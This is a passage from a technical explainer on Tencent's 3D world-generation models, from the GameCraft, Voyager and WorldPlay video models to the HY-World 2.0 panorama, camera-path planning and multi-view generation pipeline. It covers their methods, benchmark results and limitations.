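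The layers are meant to solve this problem by filling the gap with the background that the model painted behind the rock. In *SphericalDreamer*, Schnepf, Kassab and colleagues (2026) compared their own scenes with and without a second layer. With one layer, holes appeared in the background as the camera moved, and the second layer filled them.

But each layer still holds only one surface in any direction from the center. If the foreground contains a shed, one layer holds its front and another holds the field behind it, but neither holds the shed's back or interior. Hunyuan3D can supply the shed's back by generating the shed as a complete object, but it can't supply the street around the next corner, because the corner is part of the background.

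The same panorama also has less detail for distant ground. With the camera 1.6 meters above flat ground, one row of pixels covers about 1.3 centimeters of ground at a distance of 2 meters but 77 centimeters at 20 meters, so the distant ground would look blurry if you walked up to it.

Schnepf and colleagues describe the same limit for panorama-based scenes in general. Beyond a small area around the center, the image becomes distorted or the camera runs into the geometry. They solve this by generating several panoramas along a line and filling the spaces between them.

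*WorldExpand* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generates four more panoramas around the first, at positions chosen to reveal as much hidden area as possible. Most of the team works at Tencent Hunyuan, and the paper lists HY-World 1.0 among the methods that remain "tied to one observation center" even after filling in hidden layers. Tencent first addressed this problem in 2025 with Voyager, a video model that generates what a camera would see as it moves away from the center.

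## Tencent's video world models in 2025

A panorama shows only what is visible from one spot. To generate what lies farther away, Tencent adapted video generators, which can keep producing new images as the camera moves. In 2025 it presented Hunyuan-GameCraft, Voyager and HY-World 1.5, which differ mainly in what they reuse from earlier frames when generating new ones. They can't reuse everything, because a video generator can process only a limited amount of footage at once. GameCraft uses the most recent frames, Voyager uses a growing point cloud, and HY-World 1.5 uses a small selection of frames from anywhere in the video.

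### Hunyuan-GameCraft: steering a video with the keyboard

GameCraft starts from a picture and a text prompt. The user presses movement keys, and the model generates video of what the camera would see. Tencent built it on its own video generator, HunyuanVideo, and published the paper in June 2025. Tencent released the weights on August 14, according to the *Hunyuan-GameCraft* model card.

The training footage came from more than 100 big-budget games, including *Red Dead Redemption* and *Cyberpunk 2077*. Software cut the recordings into over a million 6-second clips and estimated the camera's path in each. Players mostly move forward, so Tencent also ran clips in reverse to get more backward motion. It added about 3,000 sequences with precise camera paths, rendered from 3D models.

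#### From keys to camera motion

A key is either pressed or not, which says nothing about speed. The method in *Hunyuan-GameCraft* therefore converts keys and mouse movements into a continuous description of the camera's motion:

action = (direction of movement, direction of rotation, α, β)

Here α is the speed of movement and β the speed of rotation. If a user holds W and the right arrow, the camera moves forward while turning right, so it follows a curve. At 1 degree per frame, it turns 33 degrees over a 33-frame clip. The camera can't roll sideways, but players rarely need it to.

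The program uses this motion to calculate the camera pose for each frame. It then describes the line of sight through each pixel with six numbers. A small network compresses these numbers to the size of the video's latent representation and adds them to it, so the diffusion model receives the viewing direction at every position in the picture.

#### From one clip to the next

GameCraft generates 33 frames at a time, or 1.3 seconds of video at 25 frames per second. To extend a video, it puts noise-free earlier frames in front of the noisy frames of the new clip. A mask marks the earlier frames with 1 and the new ones with 0, so the model removes noise only from the new ones.

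Giving the model more earlier frames makes the new clip match the scene better but respond less well to the keys. In the training footage, a camera moving forward usually keeps moving forward, so a model that receives a whole earlier clip learns to continue that motion, even if the user has just pressed a key to go left. A single frame contains no motion to continue, but it shows less of the scene.

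Tencent mixed the two. During training, the model received one earlier clip in 70% of cases, several clips in 5% and a single frame in 25%. The table compares this mixture with training on only one kind of history. FVD measures how much the generated videos as a group differ from real ones, and the other columns measure how far the camera strayed from the requested path. Lower is better in all three:

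| History used in training | FVD | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 1,655 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Earlier clips | 1,744 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Mixture | 1,554 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

#### Speed, results and limits

Tencent tested GameCraft on 150 pictures with 12 actions. The main comparison was with Matrix-Game, an open model built on the same video generator. GameCraft's videos contained about twice as much motion (67.2 against 31.7), and its position error was less than half as large (0.08 against 0.18). Matrix-Game scored slightly higher on image quality. In a study with 30 people, GameCraft averaged at least 4.4 out of 5 on all five criteria, while no other model averaged above 3.3.

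The full model generates one frame every four seconds. Distillation reduced it to eight denoising steps and increased the speed to 6.6 frames per second. At that speed, a clip takes 5 seconds to generate and 1.3 seconds to play, though Tencent calls this real-time. The faster model's videos contain about a third less motion, and its FVD rises to 1,883. It can run on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but Tencent warns that this is very slow and recommends 80.

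In Hunyuan-GameCraft, the user can move around but can't shoot, throw things or cause explosions. In November 2025, Tencent presented its successor, Hunyuan-GameCraft-2, as an "instruction-following" game world model.

GameCraft also cannot retrieve a place it showed long ago. If the history is one clip, a door that left the view several seconds earlier is no longer in the model's input. The GameCraft paper lists scene memory as a feature, but six months later Tencent's *HY-World 1.5* report listed GameCraft as lacking long-term consistency.

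### Voyager: a video model with a point cloud

Voyager keeps a 3D record of what it has generated. The user supplies one picture and a camera path, and the model produces a color video with a depth map for every frame. *Voyager* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) described the method in June, and Tencent released the weights in September.

The program first estimates a depth map for the input picture and turns the pixels into a point cloud. It then draws the cloud from each camera pose along the path, leaving blank any area where the cloud has no points. A diffusion model, also built on HunyuanVideo, fills in the blanks. Because each new frame comes with depth, the program can add its pixels to the cloud and use the larger cloud for the next clip.

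#### Why the model needs depth

Earlier systems gave the video model only the colors of the drawn points. When the camera approaches a tree in front of a brick house, the points on the tree spread apart and bricks show through the gaps. The colors alone don't show whether the bricks are behind the tree or part of it, but a depth map does, because it records distances, such as 3 meters for the tree and 20 for the bricks.

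Voyager receives an incomplete depth map along with each incomplete color image and completes both. It stacks the color image and the depth map into one tall picture, with a separating row between them. The network can then generate a roof's shape and its tiles together, using each to guide the other. Extra modules feed the known parts of the scene into every block of the network, because supplying them only at the start had too little effect.

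#### Keeping the point cloud small

At 960 by 540 pixels, 49 frames contain about 25 million pixels. Storing a point for each would use a lot of memory and add noise, since repeated estimates of the same wall always differ slightly. The program therefore adds a point only where the point cloud has nothing in the current view, or where the existing points belong to a surface that faces away from the camera.

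When the camera moves behind a garden wall, the points recorded from the front still appear in the image, although they belong to the other side. Their surface normals point more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the camera, so the program adds new points for the back. Huang and colleagues report that adding points selectively in this way saves almost 40% of the storage with similar visual quality.

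Colors can still change between clips even when the geometry matches. To reduce this, the program makes each clip overlap the previous one by half. It starts the overlapping part from the earlier result, averages the two versions, then adds a little noise and removes it.

#### How well it worked

Huang and colleagues trained Voyager on more than 100,000 clips, mostly videos of homes for sale. For one test, they used 150 other clips from the same collection, which made it possible to compare the generated frames with real ones. They measured PSNR, where higher is better. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula is

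PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(average squared difference between pixels)

Voyager had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 18.75 dB, slightly ahead of FlexWorld, the best of four rivals, at 18.28 dB. These scores correspond to typical pixel errors of 11.5% and 12.2% of the full range. In a second test, which scored Gaussian splats fitted to the videos, Voyager reached 18.04 dB using its own depth and 17.74 dB when another model estimated the depth afterward. FlexWorld reached 17.62 dB.

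Voyager had a larger lead on WorldScore, a benchmark with 2,000 test scenes. It averaged 77.62 out of 100, while the next-best system, WonderWorld, scored 72.69. But WonderWorld, which stores its scene in 3D, did better on camera control (92.98 against 85.95) and 3D consistency (86.87 against 81.56). Voyager scored higher for visual quality and for including the requested objects, which raised its average.

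A version of Voyager trained only on color scored 68.86 on 3D consistency. Adding depth to the training raised the score to 78.58, and the extra modules raised it to 81.56.

Huang and colleagues also gave Voyager a picture of a car leaning against a tent. Hunyuan3D 2.5, Tencent's object generator, produced both objects but put the tent too far from the car. Voyager kept them together, and in a side view the tent was visible through the car's window.

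#### Where it fails

A single Voyager generation lasts 49 frames, about two seconds. Users can link clips into several minutes of video, according to TechSpot, but they have to choose the camera path before generation starts. Slashdot's *New AI Model Turns Photos Into Explorable 3D Worlds, With Caveats*, which quotes a report from Ars Technica, points out that the results aren't true 3D models. The point clouds have no surfaces to stand on. Voyager needs at least 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Weights & Biases' *Tencent Releases HunyuanWorld Voyager for World Consistent 3D Video Generation*.

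The point cloud can also preserve mistakes. If the depth estimate puts a wall a meter too close, the points stay there and later frames have to match them. Moving objects are another problem, because a passing car would leave points everywhere a frame had shown it.

### HY-World 1.5: responding in real time

HY-World 1.5, from December 2025, again lets the user control the video live. It consists of WorldPlay, the model that generates the video, and WorldCompass, a method for training it further with reinforcement learning. The user starts with a picture or a text prompt and steers with keyboard and mouse. Typing a new prompt during the video can change the weather or start a fire in the scene.

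*WorldPlay* reports that the model produces 24 frames per second at 720p on eight Nvidia H800 data-center GPUs. It generates video in chunks of 16 frames, or two thirds of a second each.

#### Two descriptions of each movement

WorldPlay receives every movement both as a key press and as a camera pose. Key presses work in scenes of any size because the model can learn a plausible distance for each. Pressing W can move the camera several meters in a cathedral but should move it only a few centimeters in a dollhouse. But key presses don't give the camera's exact position, which the program needs to find earlier views of the same place. Camera poses do, but training on them alone was less stable because the scale varied from video to video.

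If the user supplies only keys, the program converts each one into a preset movement and calculates the pose. In a test on short videos, the position error was 0.615 with keys alone, 0.287 with poses alone and 0.113 with both.

#### Finding earlier views of a place

WorldPlay uses a fixed amount of earlier video to generate each new chunk, so every chunk takes the same time. If the model received every earlier frame, each chunk would take longer than the last. WorldPlay uses the three most recent chunks, which keep the motion smooth, and one older chunk that shows the same part of the scene. The program chooses the older chunk by comparing how much its camera's field of view overlaps with the current one and how close the two camera positions are. It also keeps the first chunk, which helps to stabilize the result.

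Suppose you pass a red door in chunk 3, walk on, and turn back in chunk 30, about 18 seconds later. The program can find chunk 3, but the model may make little use of it. Networks of this type number frames by time, and frames whose numbers are far apart tend to influence each other less. A gap of 27 chunks may also be longer than any the model was trained on.

WorldPlay solves this by renumbering the selected chunks so that they appear recent, a step called temporal reframing. The chunk showing the red door is then numbered as if it came from a moment ago. In a test before distillation, renumbering raised PSNR on return visits from 14.03 to 16.27.

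The model also needed training videos in which the camera returns to the same place, so Tencent reconstructed real scenes in 3D and rendered new videos along paths that went back to earlier positions. These videos were part of a collection of about 320,000 clips, more than half of which were recordings of people playing games.

#### Distillation without losing the memory

Before distillation, WorldPlay needed 100 passes through its network for each chunk. In video distillation, a faster model (the student) learns from a slower one (the teacher), which usually processes a short clip as a whole and receives nothing from earlier in the video. A student trained this way would learn to match videos made without any memory of the scene.

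Tencent's solution, context forcing, gives the teacher the same earlier chunks as the student. The student generates four chunks in a row, each with its own selection of history. The program collects this history, removes the four new chunks and passes the rest to the teacher. The program then adjusts the student so that its videos become statistically more like the teacher's. When the two models received different histories, training failed and the images collapsed.

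This also reduces drift, the gradual loss of quality in a long video. Training only on real footage doesn't expose a model to its own small mistakes, which it has to continue from with every chunk when in use. During context forcing, the student trains on chunks it has just generated.

The distilled model needs four passes rather than 100, and it scored 18.94 on return visits, compared with 16.27 for the slow version. The teacher scored 19.31 but can't generate video live.

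The rest of WorldPlay's speedup came from engineering. Without it, the model ran at 2.8 frames per second. Splitting the main network's work across GPUs and using lower-precision numbers raised this to 3.8. Doing the same for the VAE, which turns latent frames into images, gave the largest gain, raising the speed to 16. Sending out finished frames while the rest of the chunk was still being decoded brought it to 24.

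#### How well it recalls a scene

Tencent tested WorldPlay's memory by sending the camera along a path and back again. It compared each frame on the way back with the frame from the same position on the way out. The short test compared 61 generated frames with real video instead. The table gives PSNR for both:

| System | Long-term memory | Short video | Return trip, at least 250 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
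| WorldPlay | Selected frames | 21.92 | 18.94 |
| Gen3C | 3D cache | 21.68 | 15.37 |
| VMem | 3D cache | 19.97 | 12.77 |
| GameCraft | None | 21.05 | 10.09 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | None | 17.26 | 9.57 |

GameCraft was close to WorldPlay on short videos but did much worse on the return trip. Its score of 10.09 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 31%, compared with 11% for WorldPlay. Part of the gap came from camera control rather than memory. GameCraft's rotation error on the long paths was about 2.5 radians, or 143 degrees, compared with about 19 degrees for WorldPlay, so GameCraft's camera often faced the wrong way and couldn't have shown the right view.

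WorldPlay averaged 79.74 on WorldScore, ahead of Voyager's 77.62. It beat Voyager on every measure except how well the content matched the prompt. WonderWorld led on camera control and, by less than half a point, on 3D consistency.

The return trip in Tencent's test followed the outward path, so the earlier frames always contained the view the model had to reproduce. *SceneMemBench*, by Si and colleagues, tested the model and found new positions harder. A selected frame shows a place from only one side, so the model still has to infer the other.

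The selection can also go wrong. If a camera in the next room pointed toward the red door, its frames may be selected because its field of view overlaps with the current one, even though they show only the wall in between. Tencent acknowledges this problem. It also says that the model can generate about 30 seconds of video, and that distillation reduces the buildup of errors but does not eliminate it.

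The first public version was more limited than the one in the paper. An early page for the *HY WorldPlay* repository offered only a 480p model that started from an image. In January 2026, Tencent released the training code and a smaller, lower-quality model for graphics cards with less memory, according to a copy of the *HY-World 1.5* repository.

#### What reinforcement learning added

In its first training stages, WorldPlay learned to reproduce videos and learned to follow commands only as a side effect. It handled single movements fairly well but usually failed when the user combined them, for example by moving forward and left at once. *WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) addressed this by generating several versions of a clip, scoring them and training the model toward the better ones.

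A 3D model such as Tencent's WorldMirror 1.0 estimates how the camera moved in each version, and software checks whether the movement matches the command. A second score predicts how much people would like the images. Both scores are necessary, because image quality collapsed when Wang and colleagues rewarded only correct movement, and the model produced attractive videos in which almost nothing moved when they rewarded only image quality.

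WorldCompass generates the beginning of a video once, then makes 16 versions of only the next clip. For the last clip of a 16-clip video, this takes 15 + 16 = 31 clips, while generating 16 complete videos would take 256. It also makes the comparison fairer, because every version starts from the same history.

The program compares each version with the other 15:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

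It then combines the advantages for movement and image quality into a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = ½ + ½ × (⅔ × movement advantage + ⅓ × quality advantage) / 2

A version with average image quality but a movement advantage of 1.5 gets a weight of 0.75, so training mostly pulls the model toward it. If the movement advantage is −1.5, the weight is 0.25 and training mostly pushes the model away. To save time, the program uses only the three best and three worst versions.

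Training took three days on 64 GPUs. On videos of 381 frames, the accuracy of the larger version of WorldPlay rose from 19.7% to 54.8% on combined movements and from 64.3% to 76.6% on single ones. Many of the remaining errors were delays after the user changed direction. These tests used the same kinds of scores that the training rewarded, so they may overstate the improvement a player would notice.

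WorldCompass has no reward for remembering a place or avoiding drift, because Wang and colleagues had no reliable way to measure either. Too much WorldCompass training made long videos deteriorate, so they kept the training short.

Control remains difficult for other models as well. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 interactive models, including HY-World 1.5, on sequences of two to nine commands. No model did well in all five areas measured, and performance on navigation commands fell more than on the other three types as the sequence went on.

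### What video still couldn't provide

Unlike HY-World 1.0, GameCraft could show a windmill turning, and WorldPlay could introduce a new character while the user was exploring. The two video models also weren't confined to the area around one panorama.

Live video must be generated for as long as someone watches. Ten minutes at 24 frames per second is 14,400 frames, and a second visitor to the same scene needs another 14,400. WorldPlay used eight data-center GPUs to produce one such stream. An ordinary graphics card, by contrast, can display a stored scene any number of times.

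A game developer also can't do much with the video itself, because a wall in it can't block a character and an artist can't move a lamp. Tencent showed that a reconstruction model could turn WorldPlay's videos into point clouds, but any inconsistency between frames becomes an error in the geometry. Voyager avoided the separate reconstruction step, though its output was still a point cloud.

In HY-World 2.0, a model called WorldStereo 2.0 generates the video before anyone enters the scene. Lin describes this as a shift toward results that developers can modify and reuse. The model no longer has to keep up with a player, so it can follow camera paths that the software has planned to cover the scene.

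## HY-World 2.0: the panorama and the camera paths

HY-World 2.0 works in two modes, depending on the input. If the user supplies several photos or a video of a real place, a model called WorldMirror 2.0 reconstructs the place in a single pass. If the user supplies only a text prompt or one picture, the system has to invent most of the scene. According to the technical report *HY-World 2.0*, this takes four stages:

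1. HY-Pano 2.0 generates a panorama.
2. WorldNav plans camera paths that lead away from the panorama's center.
3. WorldStereo 2.0 generates images along these paths.
4. WorldMirror 2.0 estimates the geometry of the images, and the software fits a 3D Gaussian splatting scene to them.

HY-World 1.0 went from the panorama straight to 3D, which left users only a small area to walk in. The second and third stages of HY-World 2.0 are meant to enlarge that area. In the released code, these stages start from a finished panorama, so a real 360-degree photo could in principle replace the generated one.

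The explanations below use one example, a photo of a street with a car parked 5 meters from the camera and a house wall 12 meters away. The distances are made up.

### Placing the picture without a focal length

HY-World 1.0 needed an estimate of the camera's focal length to place the photo in the panorama. A wrong estimate distorted the photo's edges, and the model had to continue the street from them.

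HY-Pano 2.0 skips this calculation. A VAE compresses the photo, and the program divides the result into tokens, each a list of numbers describing a small patch. The panorama, still pure noise, also consists of tokens. The program joins both sets into one sequence, which a diffusion transformer processes.

Inside the transformer, an attention step lets every token draw on every other. The network computes a match score m for each pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights:

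weight of token j = exp(mⱼ) / sum of exp(m) over all tokens

For example, a panorama token where the car's door should appear might have only three photo tokens to draw on. If the door token scores 2, the wheel token 1 and the sky token 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the panorama token takes most of its information from the door token.

The network learns from examples which patches belong together. These are easy to make because a program can cut an ordinary picture out of any panorama, with any tilt and field of view, and use the whole panorama as the correct answer. The focal length still affects where things belong, but the network now has to infer its effect from the picture, for instance from how large the car looks and how quickly the curb narrows. Misleading pictures, such as a close-up of a model village, could still cause errors.

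A possible drawback is that nothing in HY-Pano 2.0's method forces the car to keep exactly the same shape. The model generates the photographed part of the panorama again along with everything else, whereas HY-World 1.0 put the photo into the panorama at a calculated position.

Tencent trained HY-Pano 2.0 on a larger and more varied collection of images than it used for the previous version. The collection again combined real panoramas with scenes rendered in Unreal Engine. Software removed panoramas that had visible stitching errors or showed the camera equipment.

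### Closing the seam

Like HY-World 1.0, HY-Pano 2.0 extends the image past its left and right edges while removing the noise, so that the two edges match. It does this in latent space, with columns copied from the opposite edge, a technique called circular padding. After the VAE has restored the full-size image, the program blends the pixels along the edges:

pixel = (1 − w) × first version + w × second version

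The weight w rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the strip where the two versions overlap. If the edge cuts through a second parked car whose paint has a brightness of 200 in one version and 180 in the other, a pixel a quarter of the way across the strip gets 195.

By one measure, the seams in HY-World 2.0's panoramas are slightly worse than in HY-World 1.0's, although Tencent's report calls the new panoramas perfectly seamless. In *Squaring-the-Sphere*, Zuo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the two generators on four sets of pictures, and HY-Pano 2.0 had the larger seam error on all four. On indoor scenes, its error was 0.0121, compared with 0.0080 for the older model. Zuo and colleagues caution that differences at around 0.01 may be invisible, but on their own pictures the errors were higher, at 0.0199 and 0.0154. The whole team works at Tencent, and several members also worked on HY-World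 2.0, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

### How much better the panoramas are

Tencent compared HY-Pano 2.0 with HY-World 1.0 and two other systems for each type of input. CLIP measured the match with the prompt or picture. Q-Align, the model that rates images, scored each panorama both as a flat rectangle and as 12 ordinary views cut from it. Higher is better throughout:

| Measure | Text: 2.0 | Text: 1.0 | Text: best other | Picture: 2.0 | Picture: 1.0 | Picture: best other |
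|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP match with input | 0.258 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.844 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Quality, ordinary views | 4.103 | 3.992 | 3.788 | 4.026 | 3.317 | 2.938 |
| Quality, flat panorama | 4.403 | 4.493 | 4.436 | 4.277 | 4.076 | 3.868 |
| Aesthetics, ordinary views | 3.376 | 3.404 | 2.882 | 3.208 | 2.638 | 2.445 |
| Aesthetics, flat panorama | 4.247 | 4.186 | 4.072 | 4.056 | 3.767 | 3.646 |

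With a picture as input, HY-Pano 2.0 leads on all five measures, and the quality of the ordinary views rises by 0.7 points. With text as input, it scores close to HY-World 1.0, which stays ahead on the quality of the flat panorama and the aesthetics of the ordinary views. DiT360, the best of the other systems on text, also beats HY-Pano 2.0 on the quality of the flat panorama. That measure is probably less important than the aesthetics of the ordinary views, since people exploring the scene never see the panorama in its flat form.

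The gains are larger with pictures, which would make sense if placing the photo had been the weak point. But Tencent changed the training data and the model's size at the same time, and the table can't separate these effects. The table also has no direct test of placement. CLIP compares the content of images, so a panorama with the car at the wrong angle could still score well.

In their comparison, Zuo and colleagues support the improvement with pictures. Apart from the seam, HY-Pano 2.0 beat HY-World 1.0 on every measure in three of the four test sets. In the fourth, a set of indoor panoramas, the older model was ahead on two measures, including geometry near the horizon. HY-Pano 2.0 improved most in how well the panorama matched the text description, scoring 4.38 against 3.12 on one set. It was also clearly better in the views straight up and straight down.

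Those two directions are difficult because of the panorama's format. Every row of the rectangle has the same number of pixels, but the circle it represents shrinks toward the top and bottom. At an angle φ above or below the horizon, the format stretches everything sideways by

stretch = 1 / cos φ

In the panorama, a branch 60 degrees above the horizon appears twice as wide as it should, and one at 80 degrees appears almost six times as wide. Image generators learn mostly from ordinary photos, which don't have this kind of stretching.

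Zuo and colleagues avoid the stretching by generating the scene as the faces of a cube, arranged on one canvas so that neighboring faces touch. They tested this by training Alibaba's image generator, Qwen-Image, once with each format. The cube layout reduced the left-right seam error from 0.0209 to 0.0103. It raised the geometry score by 0.115 near the horizon but by only 0.045 near the top and bottom, where one would have expected the larger gain.

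### What the smaller download contains

Tencent released the panorama generator in two versions. The *HY-World 2.0* model card lists HY-Pano-2, with about 80 billion parameters, and HY-Pano-2-Qwen, with about 425 million. It doesn't name a base model for either.

At two bytes per parameter, the larger version takes up about 160 gigabytes, far more than any gaming graphics card can hold. It has the same number of parameters as Tencent's image generator HunyuanImage 3.0, which needs at least three GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, according to Replicate's *hunyuan image 3*. Tencent also thanks the HunyuanImage project in the model card, so HY-Pano-2 is probably a version of HunyuanImage 3.0.

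The smaller version is almost certainly not a complete generator. Its name points to Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters, and its size suggests an adapter, a set of extra weights that works only together with a base model. A common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each of the original weight matrices W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow ones:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, the two together contain 384,000, or about 4% as many. *Qwen 360 Diffusion*, on Hugging Face, is an adapter of this type that turns Qwen-Image into a panorama generator. Tencent (2025) had also released the panorama generators of HY-World 1.0 as add-ons to Flux.

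If HY-Pano-2-Qwen works the same way, users would also have to download Qwen-Image, which is about 40 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The smaller version would then need about a quarter of the larger one's memory, rather than the 0.5% that the parameter counts suggest. Tencent's report gives only one set of scores for HY-Pano 2.0, so it's unclear how much quality users lose by choosing the smaller version.

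### From the panorama to a point cloud

WorldNav needs the car's position to plan a path around it. It cuts the panorama into 42 overlapping ordinary views, and a depth model called MoGe2 estimates the distances in each. MoGe2's own procedure for panoramas uses 12 views. Tencent increased the number to get better geometry, and moved the alignment of the views to the GPU to keep the computation manageable.

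As with the layers in HY-World 1.0, each estimate comes with its own scale. In simplified form, the program looks for a scale s for each view that minimizes

sum over overlaps of (log(sᵢ × dᵢ) − log(sⱼ × dⱼ))²

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the distances that two overlapping views give for the same point. One scale has to stay fixed, since multiplying all the scales by the same number changes nothing.

Solving for all the views together prevents errors from accumulating around the circle. Suppose there were three views, and the scale had to change by factors of 1.25, 0.80 and 1.03 from each view to the next. These factors multiply to 1.03 over a full turn, so aligning the views one after another would leave a 3% jump where the last meets the first. The joint solution spreads that jump across the three overlaps, with about 1% at each.

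The program then removes the sky, which has no meaningful distance, and the unreliable points at the edges of objects. For example, a pixel on the car's outline may get a distance of 8 meters, which would leave a point floating between the car and the wall.

All later stages use the resulting panoramic point cloud to guide the new images and put them on a common scale. As in HY-World 1.0, the program also joins the points into a lower-resolution mesh, which it uses to check for collisions.

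### Finding out where the camera can go

Next, WorldNav locates the landmarks worth looking at and the obstacles in the way. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, names the main ones in the panorama, and SAM3, a model that outlines objects, marks their pixels. Because the program already has a distance for every pixel, it can turn the car's pixels into a group of 3D points with a center. It discards points that lie far from the rest, such as those from the house wall visible through the car's windows.

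To find where the camera can move, the program uses Recast Navigation, an open-source tool that games use to steer computer-controlled characters. The tool produces a navigation mesh, or NavMesh, which maps the walkable surfaces as connected polygons.

A NavMesh made from one estimated panorama has flaws, and Tencent corrects them in three steps. The program first moves misplaced polygon corners onto the ground. It then trims the edges of the map so that the camera doesn't scrape along walls. Finally, it connects isolated areas with new polygons, so that the camera can, for example, cross from the sidewalk to the road even if an error in the estimated depth separates them.

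### Five types of path

WorldNav plans up to 35 paths, all starting from the center of the panorama. It uses fixed rules rather than a trained model, and pairs each path with a text instruction for the image generator in the next stage.

| Type of path | Maximum number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 9 | Show the scene in general from new positions |
| Surrounding | 5 | Show the main objects from all accessible sides |
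| Reconstruct-aware | 10 | Fill gaps in the geometry |
| Wandering | 3 | Reach the far ends of the scene |
| Aerial | 8 | Add views from above |

For the regular paths, the program divides the panorama into three views, each 120 degrees wide. It places a target in the center of each view, at the median distance of everything in it, and moves the camera around this target. The camera moves up by 45 degrees on one path and 120 degrees to the left or right on others. If the target is 12 meters away, the upward movement ends about 8.5 meters above it, and a full sideways movement ends almost 21 meters from the starting point. On a narrow street the camera would hit a house before getting that far, so the program checks for collisions and drops paths on which the camera would hardly move. WorldStereo 2.0 generates the upward movement first because the overview helps keep the background consistent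 in later images.

A surrounding path circles an important object, in this case the car. The circle is wider for larger objects so that the whole object fits in the picture. The program tests 72 points on the circle, one every 5 degrees. If the wall blocks 24 neighboring points behind the car, the remaining 48 form an arc of 235 degrees. The program removes the ends of the arc if they deviate from the circle, then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route, to lead the camera from the center of the panorama to the arc.

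The reconstruct-aware paths target places that the panorama couldn't show. In the mesh, these places appear as stretched triangles, such as those between the car's roof and the wall 7 meters behind it. If neighboring points on the car are 3 centimeters apart, such a triangle is more than 200 times as long as it is wide. WorldNav searches for triangles above a certain length-to-width ratio, groups them and links each group to the nearest landmark. It then picks a position from which the camera can look into the gap and moves the camera around it.

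The ratio has to be high enough to leave out the road. From a camera 1.6 meters above the ground, the triangles on the road 20 meters away are already about 12 times as long as they are wide, because the camera sees the surface at a low angle.

Wandering paths go as far as the NavMesh allows. The program divides the map into eight sectors around the starting point and finds the point in each that is the longest walk away. On a street, this sends the camera toward both ends and perhaps into a side alley. Tencent limits these paths to three, so most sectors don't get one.

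Finally, the aerial paths repeat the surrounding and wandering paths with the camera pitched by 45 degrees for a bird's-eye view, so there are at most eight (five plus three). When the camera is under a balcony or a tree, the program reduces the angle until the view is clear.

The number of camera paths depends on what is in the scene, because the surrounding and reconstruct-aware paths need objects. An empty square would get at most 15 paths: nine regular, three wandering and three aerial.

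### The evidence for the paths

Tencent supports this design with pictures but reports no scores for it. The pictures show the same scenes fitted first to the panorama alone, then with images added from one or two types of path at a time. With only the panorama, the scenes have large holes. The regular paths remove most of the holes but leave the sides and backs of a car, a cabin and an arcade machine incomplete. The surrounding and reconstruct-aware paths fill in these missing parts. Wandering paths sharpen distant walls and floors, and aerial paths give the user more freedom to look from above.

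Each step also adds images, which would probably improve the scene even if the program had chosen the camera positions at random. A fairer test would compare different plans with the same number of images. Tencent also added the surrounding and reconstruct-aware paths together, so the pictures don't show whether a scene needs both.

The plan also depends on the first panorama. If HY-Pano 2.0 draws the house wall at an odd angle, the point cloud, the NavMesh and the paths will all contain the same mistake. *Valerant* (2026), which describes a rival system for making game maps from one image, argues that later stages of HY-World 2.0 can amplify such errors, so that new views don't match the panorama or each other. People preferred Valerant's results in 83% of comparisons, and an AI judge preferred them in 80%. Valerant's developers reported these figures, which cover the generated views as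 a whole and so don't show how much of the difference came from the panorama.

Other researchers have tried simpler plans. *Genie Sim PanoWorld* (2026) also builds a NavMesh from a panorama, for indoor scenes, but uses only paths that explore different sectors and loops that return to their start. Its generator produces a whole panorama at every step, so the plan only has to set the camera's position, not its direction. Yin and colleagues reduce the plan further, to four additional panoramas, and then use the final stage of HY-World 2.0 to build the scene. HY-World 2.0 needs its many paths partly because it generates ordinary pictures with a limited field of view.

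## WorldStereo 2.0: generating the missing views

WorldNav supplies up to 35 camera paths, but the panorama is still the only picture of the street. WorldStereo 2.0 generates what the camera would see along each path, including the back of the parked car. The car's details have to match across paths. If it has a roof rack on one path and none on the next, the final stage has to build one car from contradictory pictures, and the result will be blurred.

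The model has about 17 billion parameters, according to the *HY-World 2.0* model card. Its predecessor comes from *WorldStereo* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Zhejiang University and Tencent.

### Several short clips instead of one long video

One long video could show a scene from all sides and keep it consistent, but long videos take a lot of computation and tend to be lower in quality. Generating a video piece by piece, as WorldPlay does, takes less computation, but errors build up and the video follows the requested camera path less precisely.

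Zhang and colleagues instead generated several clips of 81 frames, each along its own path, and gave the model two memories to keep the clips consistent. The model removes noise from all the frames in a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones.

WorldStereo 1.0 builds on Wan 2.1, Alibaba's video generator with 14 billion parameters, and on Uni3C, an earlier method of camera control. Its developers left Wan unchanged and trained additional networks around it. In their test on 100 pictures, WorldStereo 1.0 without its memories had a rotation error of 0.132, compared with 0.678 for Tencent's older Voyager, which also took about twice as long.

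### Why fast camera motion blurs

The VAE in WorldStereo 1.0 compresses a video in time as well as in width and height. It encodes the first frame alone and combines each later group of four frames into one latent frame, so 81 frames become 1 + 80 / 4 = 21 latent frames.

This works well when the camera moves slowly. Each position in a latent frame describes an area of 8 by 8 pixels in four successive frames. If the area shows the same piece of wall in all four frames, describing them takes little more information than describing one.

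Suppose the picture is 768 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, and the camera turns 3 degrees per frame. An object in the center moves about 20 pixels between neighboring frames and about 61 pixels from the first of the four frames to the last. The same latent position then has to encode four different parts of the scene, and the VAE loses some of the detail. According to *HY-World 2.0*, this causes motion blur and distorted shapes, even when the VAE only compresses and restores real frames.

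In HY-World 2.0, every frame helps determine the 3D scene, so a frame blurred during a fast turn could leave blur on the car. Someone watching a film may not notice such a frame. A slower camera would avoid the blur but waste most of its frames on nearly identical views.

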